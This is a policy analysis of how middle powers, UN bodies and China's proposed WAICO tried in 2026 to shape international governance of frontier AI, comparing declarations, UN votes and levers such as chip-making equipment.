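Governments with no say in a deal between the United States and China can still try to write their own terms. In autumn 2026, two groups of these governments published non-binding declarations on frontier AI, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories of either. Most of the governments involved were middle powers, states that have economic or diplomatic weight but do not lead in the technology. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about which states count as middle powers. Some researchers want middle powers to go much further and sign a treaty against superintelligence that would put growing pressure on every state outside it.

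### The call from Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains requests to three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
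- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can require tests of its own models, but only a government can require that company's competitors to test theirs.

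Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. The signatories cite warnings that AI may be advancing too fast to manage but do not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes. If a company finished a model next month that could break into hospital networks unaided, the statement would not settle whether the model had crossed a threshold, who should call governments together or what they could do.

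Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text does not mention that model or explain why the sponsors left the institution's form open. They probably wanted more signatures. Leaders from Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates could agree to explore an institution without deciding whether it could inspect their data centres, who would pay for it or whether any state would have a veto. Leaving the form open also gives the United States and China something to negotiate if they join later.

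The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. France is not on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, so another may have joined. Stanciuc still listed France, Britain, Japan and India as absent.

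On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether his country was taking the lead internationally, he pointed to domestic legislation and Canada's funding for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

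Other critics thought the appeal was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison. Enforcing those laws could be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it depends partly on the US government prosecuting companies that it wants to keep ahead of China.

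### The Paris Call

President Macron met with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, and the meeting ended with a declaration open to firms as well as governments. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September appeal and several earlier declarations and meetings as groundwork.

The first six governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), which gives the list from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society groups. Global News also names Japan as an initial endorser, but Japan is not on that list. More leaders had signed by the Barbados summit later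 that month.

The table compares the September text with the Paris commitments, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes them.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | A common framework; developers let qualified independent experts test their models |
| Test results | Nothing specific | Non-sensitive results go into a public repository in a standard format |
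| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Early warnings, and a study of a new cooperation mechanism |
| Stopping a model | Nothing specific | Developers set up ways to interrupt their models |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing specific | Governments open secure, confidential channels |
| Large-scale harm | Nothing specific | Governments clarify who is liable, including across borders |

Google and Meta did not sign Macron's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the companies that did sign had accepted no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked means of enforcement. OpenAI, for instance, has promised a way to interrupt its models but would decide for itself when to use it. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes that no international authority could order it to do so. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law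 professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up.

The most useful part of the declaration may be the promise to publish test results in a standard format. Outsiders could compare one company's models with another's and would notice if a company stopped reporting. But developers have a reason to call awkward results sensitive, and the declaration has no regulator to overrule them.

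American companies joined the Paris Call without their government. Bessent took part in the discussion but did not sign. The EU's Code of Practice also attracted American firms, but it is backed by the AI Act's fines. A company that breaks its Paris promises risks only its reputation.

### Britain and the G20

Britain took part in the Paris meeting but was not among the first signatories of either declaration. On 12 November it signed a separate statement with Norway, the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The two governments undertake to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI and research. The UK's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart would share testing practices. The statement expressly creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

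The ministers also promised to look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives could reinforce each other internationally. That could matter in 2027, when Britain will chair the G20, since Norway is not a member. According to Stanciuc, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that he plans to put AI at the front of the agenda and promote international standards.

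A G20 chair has some influence because it proposes topics and circulates drafts. But the G20 works by consensus, and its communiqués are not binding. Only five countries on the September list belong to it (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey), along with the EU, so Britain could not rely on a friendly majority even if the G20 decided by vote. Britain signed neither declaration, which may make it a more acceptable broker to Washington, but it would still need Trump to accept the text and not regard it as another globalist scheme.

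### Proposals for a binding coalition

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, propose a treaty that could begin without either superpower. They argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone, so without such a treaty it may end up making the "Vassal's Wager". It allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody can challenge. It must also hope that the superpower avoids a catastrophe, which the middle power can do little or nothing to prevent.

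Under the proposed treaty, members would ban the development of superintelligence and restrict trade with outsiders, tightening the restrictions as more states joined. If Norway, Canada and Kenya joined first and stopped buying AI services from American companies, those companies would lose little revenue. If the EU, Japan and South Korea joined too, the companies would lose some of their largest foreign markets, and the factories that make their chips could lose essential equipment and memory. In Barrett's model of joining a treaty, a small group harms itself by carrying out a trade threat. The coalition would reduce this problem by saving the costliest measures until more states had joined.

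Trade pressure might not stop a government that expected superintelligence to make foreign markets unimportant, so the proposal also relies on deterrence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes this as threatening to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the paper with openly stating what success would require. But he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because he considers that policy too strategically important and too easy a way to win votes at home.

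Timing is another weakness. Members would restrain themselves from the start, while pressure on outsiders would build only as the coalition grew. A superpower could use the early years to develop AI faster. It could also offer important states separate deals, as the United States did with Canada and Japan after leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Gradual pressure works best if AI advances slowly, but in that case governments have less reason to form the coalition.

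A related proposal would give states that do not lead in AI shared means to monitor and stop AI projects. It extends "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. They described a situation in which a state close to dominating others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The proposal's international organisation would concentrate most frontier computing power in a few secure sites and coordinate safe development there. Either the organisation or individual states could intervene if a project crossed agreed thresholds, which would change as AI advanced. To act quickly, the organisation would at first copy the European Coal and Steel Community of 1952, whose High Authority could issue binding decisions to companies in six countries.

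That would allow some of the work that Amadori and colleagues want to forbid, but it needs chips that the founders do not have. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States held about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, and China 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Middle powers could watch data centres by satellite and follow chip sales, but to halt a project in Texas they would need a cyberattack or military force, and the United States would presumably treat either as an attack on itself.

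### Dutch and Japanese chip-making equipment

Middle powers' strongest source of leverage is the machinery for making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that coats silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for this process, and Japanese companies make most of the chemicals. At present, no manufacturer can greatly expand its output of the best AI chips without supplies from the Netherlands and Japan.

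Japan and the Netherlands have restricted exports before, but at American urging and against China. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld a licence ASML needed to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. After an understanding with Washington in early 2023, Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under export control that July, and the Netherlands began to require licences for some older ASML machines in September.

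Using this power against the United States would be much harder. Nvidia's best chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan or make Taiwan's chipmaker promise not to serve American developers that broke the treaty's limits. Factories would also keep the machines they already own, so an embargo would slow the growth of computing power long before it stopped anyone from training a model. A ban on spare parts and servicing would act faster.

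The United States could also retaliate directly against ASML. The company makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and chipmakers also need American tools and design software. In the long run, each side could stop the other from producing advanced chips. The Dutch government therefore has reason to expect the US government to listen to it, but it has little power to impose a treaty.

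China can retaliate too. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an order to take control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

The two countries also differ politically. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and its foreign minister has insisted that the Netherlands decides its own export controls. Japan was on neither official list of signatories and relies on American forces for its defence. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could oversee models in different ways, according to Libnanews. The Netherlands could act without Japan, because one missing machine is enough to hold up a new factory, but it would then face the retaliation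 alone.

### Markets, data centres, researchers and votes

The other levers are easier to use than chip-making equipment, but each is weaker.

| Lever | Likely US retaliation | Dependence on US models | Divisions among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to markets | Tariffs or special taxes | Firms and public services lose the best models | Governments disagree about how strictly to regulate |
| Data-centre sites | No further chips | Hosts rent computing power from the same US firms | Countries compete for the investment |
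| Researchers | Better pay and easier visas in America | Many need US models and chips for their work | Countries recruit from one another |
| Votes at the UN | Usually little | Hardly matters | States vote for texts that they would not sign as treaties |

The global minimum tax shows how American pressure can work. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax, and the G20 endorsed the plan. If a foreign company's home country taxed it below that rate, members could collect the difference. In January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and Congress then considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. That June the rest of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the proposed taxes. The same month, Trump broke off trade talks with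 Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada withdrew the tax within days.

Retaliation doesn't always succeed. The EU has kept the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models despite American complaints. But European governments would have to give up far more under a treaty that barred the best American models from Europe, because their economies use those models.

In June 2026, the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, which showed other countries how exposed they were. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president sought access through "trusted partners". He welcomed American recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the ban "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that European Commission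 president Ursula von der Leyen argued for sharing because Europe and America use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. This interdependence gives Europe an argument to make in Washington, but it also means that a quarrel would hurt both sides.

Data centres abroad offer more physical leverage. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, hosts a large site for the American-led Stargate project. *How can the middle powers avoid getting*, a newsletter from the research group Forethought on bargaining before superintelligence, suggests putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, to give the United States a reason to keep its promises. But a host that seized such a site could expect no more American chips, and developers could move later projects elsewhere.

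Governments can do little to stop researchers from moving to the United States, because human rights law protects the freedom to leave one's country, but they can pay researchers to stay. Karadeglija reports that Canada is investing C$150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI. Such researchers would help a coalition more by serving as independent evaluators than by being unavailable to the United States.

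Votes are the easiest kind of influence for such a coalition to gain. The 20 countries on the September list make up about a tenth of the UN's members. A larger group could get a treaty adopted by majority, as supporters of the landmine ban did outside the UN, but that would not make the leading AI states join.

Many of these governments want to build frontier AI as well as control it. Norway joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for AI and other new technologies, four months before launching its call for control. The Norwegian Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries cites better market access for Norwegian companies as a reason in *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Two months earlier, Norway and Canada had agreed to explore working together on frontier models and to reduce their dependence on others' technology, according to the Norwegian government's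 *Canada-Norway joint statement on AI* (2026). Global News reports that Canada is putting $1.6 billion into Cohere, a Canadian developer that signed the Paris Call.

Macron takes a similar position. He said in December that Europeans "can win this race", as Mistral and ASML announced plans for European computing capacity (*8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Under a strict ban, France and Canada would have to hold back companies they are helping to grow. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small partnerships in which each country contributes what it does best. These would be easier to form than a treaty, though partners that built frontier models would have more to lose from later limits.

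Large coalitions are also more likely to lose a member under pressure. If 20 states each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping an export ban for a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If any member could supply the banned product, one defection might defeat the ban. ASML's machines are unusual because only the Netherlands has to keep the ban.

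### Whether the early texts will shape a later one

The September call has had some visible influence on other diplomatic texts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it and repeated its proposal for an institution that could convene states at capability thresholds, Hindustan Times reports. The Paris Call cites it and takes up testing and incident reporting. But most of the governments in the Paris Call had already signed the September call, and some of the September call's ideas were older. AI companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to define thresholds for severe risks and to say how they would respond. The Paris Call also commits only to a study of a cooperation mechanism, while the September call proposed an institution.

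Common words such as "transparent" in a later treaty would therefore be weak evidence that the Norwegian-Finnish text had influenced it. A duty to convene governments when a model crossed a threshold would be stronger evidence, especially if negotiating records showed that the duty came from that text and that the United States or China had at first opposed it. If the two powers instead negotiated their own text and let others comment on it, the middle powers would have gained little from starting early.

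The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency is a partly encouraging precedent. In 1955 the United States and seven friendly governments worked on a draft. The next year they brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, and the twelve revised it together, including the rules on who would sit on the agency's board. The plan for the agency survived the larger negotiation, and the agency began work in 1957. But the precedent is weaker for a coalition that starts without the United States, which was in the original group and had nuclear technology that the others wanted.

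Norway and Finland have no comparable offer to make. Moving first will probably help them get an institution discussed but give them little influence over how strict its rules are. Their best chance of more influence is to write detailed rules on testing and incident reports before Britain starts drafting for the G20. Several leading American companies have already accepted such rules in outline.

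## The United Nations process and China's proposed AI organisation

The United Nations and China have set up forums where any government can discuss AI, even one without an AI industry. The UN's are a scientific panel and a yearly conference. China's is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, and 38 states have signed its founding agreement. None of these bodies can limit what a developer trains, but they matter because a later treaty might be drafted in one of them.

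### A scientific panel and a yearly conference

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, without a vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Denmark welcomed the consensus on behalf of the EU. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and warned that the bloc had been flexible in the talks but had not given up its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity and a real part in decisions.

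The panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years. It reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects and reports once a year to the Dialogue. The report should be useful to governments but is not allowed to tell them what to do, and it does not cover military AI. The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand its data.

The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York, alongside other UN meetings, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Companies and campaigners can attend as well as governments. After the 2027 meeting in New York, the Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy.

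The consensus lasted less than six months. The Secretary-General chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, and on 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and criticised how its members were chosen. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine objected to a Russian member. According to the UN's record, the Group of 77 regretted that anyone had called a vote.

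The panel's terms allow at most two members of any one nationality, and the United States and China have two each. The panel cannot make rules, but the American government still rejected it. It would presumably object more strongly to a body that could make them.

The Assembly held a briefing on the panel on 19 June, transcribed in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's members, who had taken office less than five months earlier, were due to present their first annual report there. Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO* reports that Iran, for example, used the meeting to propose a regional AI academy, a fund for start-ups and regional rules against using AI to attack civilians. No state took on a new duty, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue can create one.

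The meetings do not seem to have brought the United States and China closer. At the Security Council in September, the American representative again rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation on safety, according to the Russian technology site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that "some major powers" wanted to keep their technological lead through monopoly.

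### The vote of November 2026

Russia then tabled a draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved it on 24 November, according to a statement by Russia's UN mission quoted on the Russian news site 72news. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the vote as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and cites the UN press release of 25 November, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*. Russian newspapers, including Kommersant, give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade vote in the same committee, so it may have mixed up the two. The draft passes on either count because abstentions do not affect the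 majority.

The 13-point draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and asks for wider access for developing nations.

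The objections were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, possibly the review of the Global Digital Compact, before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States, however, objected to the content, which it said favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia answered that the draft did not duplicate any existing process.

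Norway voted against the draft two months after it had asked for an international institution that would build on UN bodies. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told the Assembly in September that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global AI standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). European governments therefore seem to accept writing AI rules at the UN but did not want Russia to define the task. The Trump administration objects both to Russia defining the task and to writing the rules at the UN.

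Supporters included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. Some developing countries had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

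| Date | Subject | Who proposed or led it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | United States | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Help for developing countries in building AI capacity | China | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Costa Rica and Spain led the talks | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | Secretary-General | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
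| November 2026 | Support for the panel and the Dialogue | Russia | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining (committee only) |

In 2024 the United States backed China's resolution, which 140 countries supported, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The Russian draft covered a similar subject, so the split in 2026 had more to do with the draft's sponsor and the new American government than with the idea of helping poorer countries.

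The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December, and no plenary vote had been reported by early that month. The same states sit in the committees and the plenary, so the plenary usually confirms what a committee has approved. If adopted, the resolution would only be a recommendation. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can bind states on the organisation's own affairs, such as its budget, which is why it could create the panel and appoint its members. It cannot make a state license its AI developers, whereas some Security Council resolutions do bind all members.

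### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* says the proposal did not win formal approval that year. President Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

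The 29 original signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to EIN Presswire's copy of a Chinese government notice, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*. By November the total was 38. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article published in Singapore, points out that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29, and none was among the next eight.

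Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It is outside the UN system but promises to work with the UN. Tehran Times adds that the agreement sets no conditions on members' political systems, and that the organisation will help developing countries build AI capacity and shape rules and technical standards. The announced aims do not include inspecting developers or limiting the models they train.

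In November, China became the first state to ratify the agreement creating the organisation, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational at the time. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the news agency Tatar-inform.

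It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian business site Klerk says it takes effect on 26 November 2026, but gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two. The official announcements of the signing also leave out how many ratifications are needed, how members will vote and who will pay. Without the voting rules, outsiders cannot tell whether China could block a decision or be outvoted.

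Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023 and said every nation needs a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading institution. The Business Times article takes the view that WAICO could influence how countries use AI without any formal authority, though it says Western observers tend to dismiss the organisation as a show.

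### What a host gains and loses

An international organisation's staff prepare its meetings, write the background papers and often produce the first draft of a decision. Staff in Shanghai will probably include many people recruited in China, and visiting officials will see Chinese models first. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If these were divided equally among the 37 other signatories, each would get about 27 a year. In a government with a dozen AI specialists, even 27 people trained on Chinese systems could have a lot of influence over which systems it buys and which standards it adopts.

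Founding members also settle the first budget and rules of procedure, and later members usually have to accept them. As the agreement's depositary, China keeps the original text and receives the ratifications, but this gives it little extra influence because the law of treaties requires a depositary to act impartially.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank shows how much a host can gain when it provides money. China proposed the bank in 2013 and based it in Beijing. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany, France and Italy were among the 57 founding members, partly because they wanted contracts and a say in the bank's standards. China began with about 26 per cent of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 75 per cent. WAICO has so far announced nothing comparable to the bank's $100 billion of capital, and none of those four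 countries has joined.

With the United States outside WAICO, China's proposed organisation, its rules would not cover most of the companies that train frontier models. Rivals are also forming groups, such as the American-led Pax Silica. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to initiate a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Kazakhstan signed both WAICO's agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish call for control of frontier AI. A government that can turn to several forums has a better fallback if it dislikes the terms in one of them, which weakens every host's bargaining position.

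Introducing the first text at the UN avoids the problem of states staying away but gives the sponsor less control. In December 2019 a Russian resolution to start talks on a cybercrime treaty passed by 79 votes to 60, almost the same result as in November 2026. The United States and European governments opposed it but joined the talks, where they narrowed the list of crimes and added human rights safeguards. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. Russia got the subject and forum it wanted, but its opponents wrote much of the text. The 2026 draft is a weaker start because it does not open treaty negotiations.

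### Access and frontier risk

Many developing countries worry more about being left out of existing AI than about a future superintelligence. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, found that in September governments outside the West and China mostly asked for access, capacity and a larger part in making rules. Some also wanted restraint. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

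Pakistan's worry is reasonable. A cap on the largest training runs would have little direct effect on most developing countries, because they have no company near the limit. But it could keep the existing leaders ahead and leave everyone else renting their models. Limits on chip exports, which most plans for a cap rely on, would make it harder for a country like Pakistan to build its own computing capacity.

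The conflict is sharpest over models whose weights anyone can download. A hospital in Lusaka could run such a model on its own machines, and no foreign government could cut off its access the way the United States cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A government that puts frontier risk first sees that independence as the danger, because nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to help people attack hospitals.

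However, both groups have a reason to pay for capable regulators. Malaysia could not say which Chinese companies were using its data centres because it had never collected the information. A treaty on frontier AI would need officials in many countries who could check chip registers, test models and report incidents. Those officials would also help their governments choose and supervise the AI that the governments buy.

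The parties to the Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar difference by paying poorer countries' costs of compliance. Countries that want limits on frontier AI could likewise offer computing time, training and access to models to states that accept those limits. China is already offering training without asking for limits in return, so states may want more in exchange for accepting them. But richer governments could easily offer more than China's 5,000 training places.
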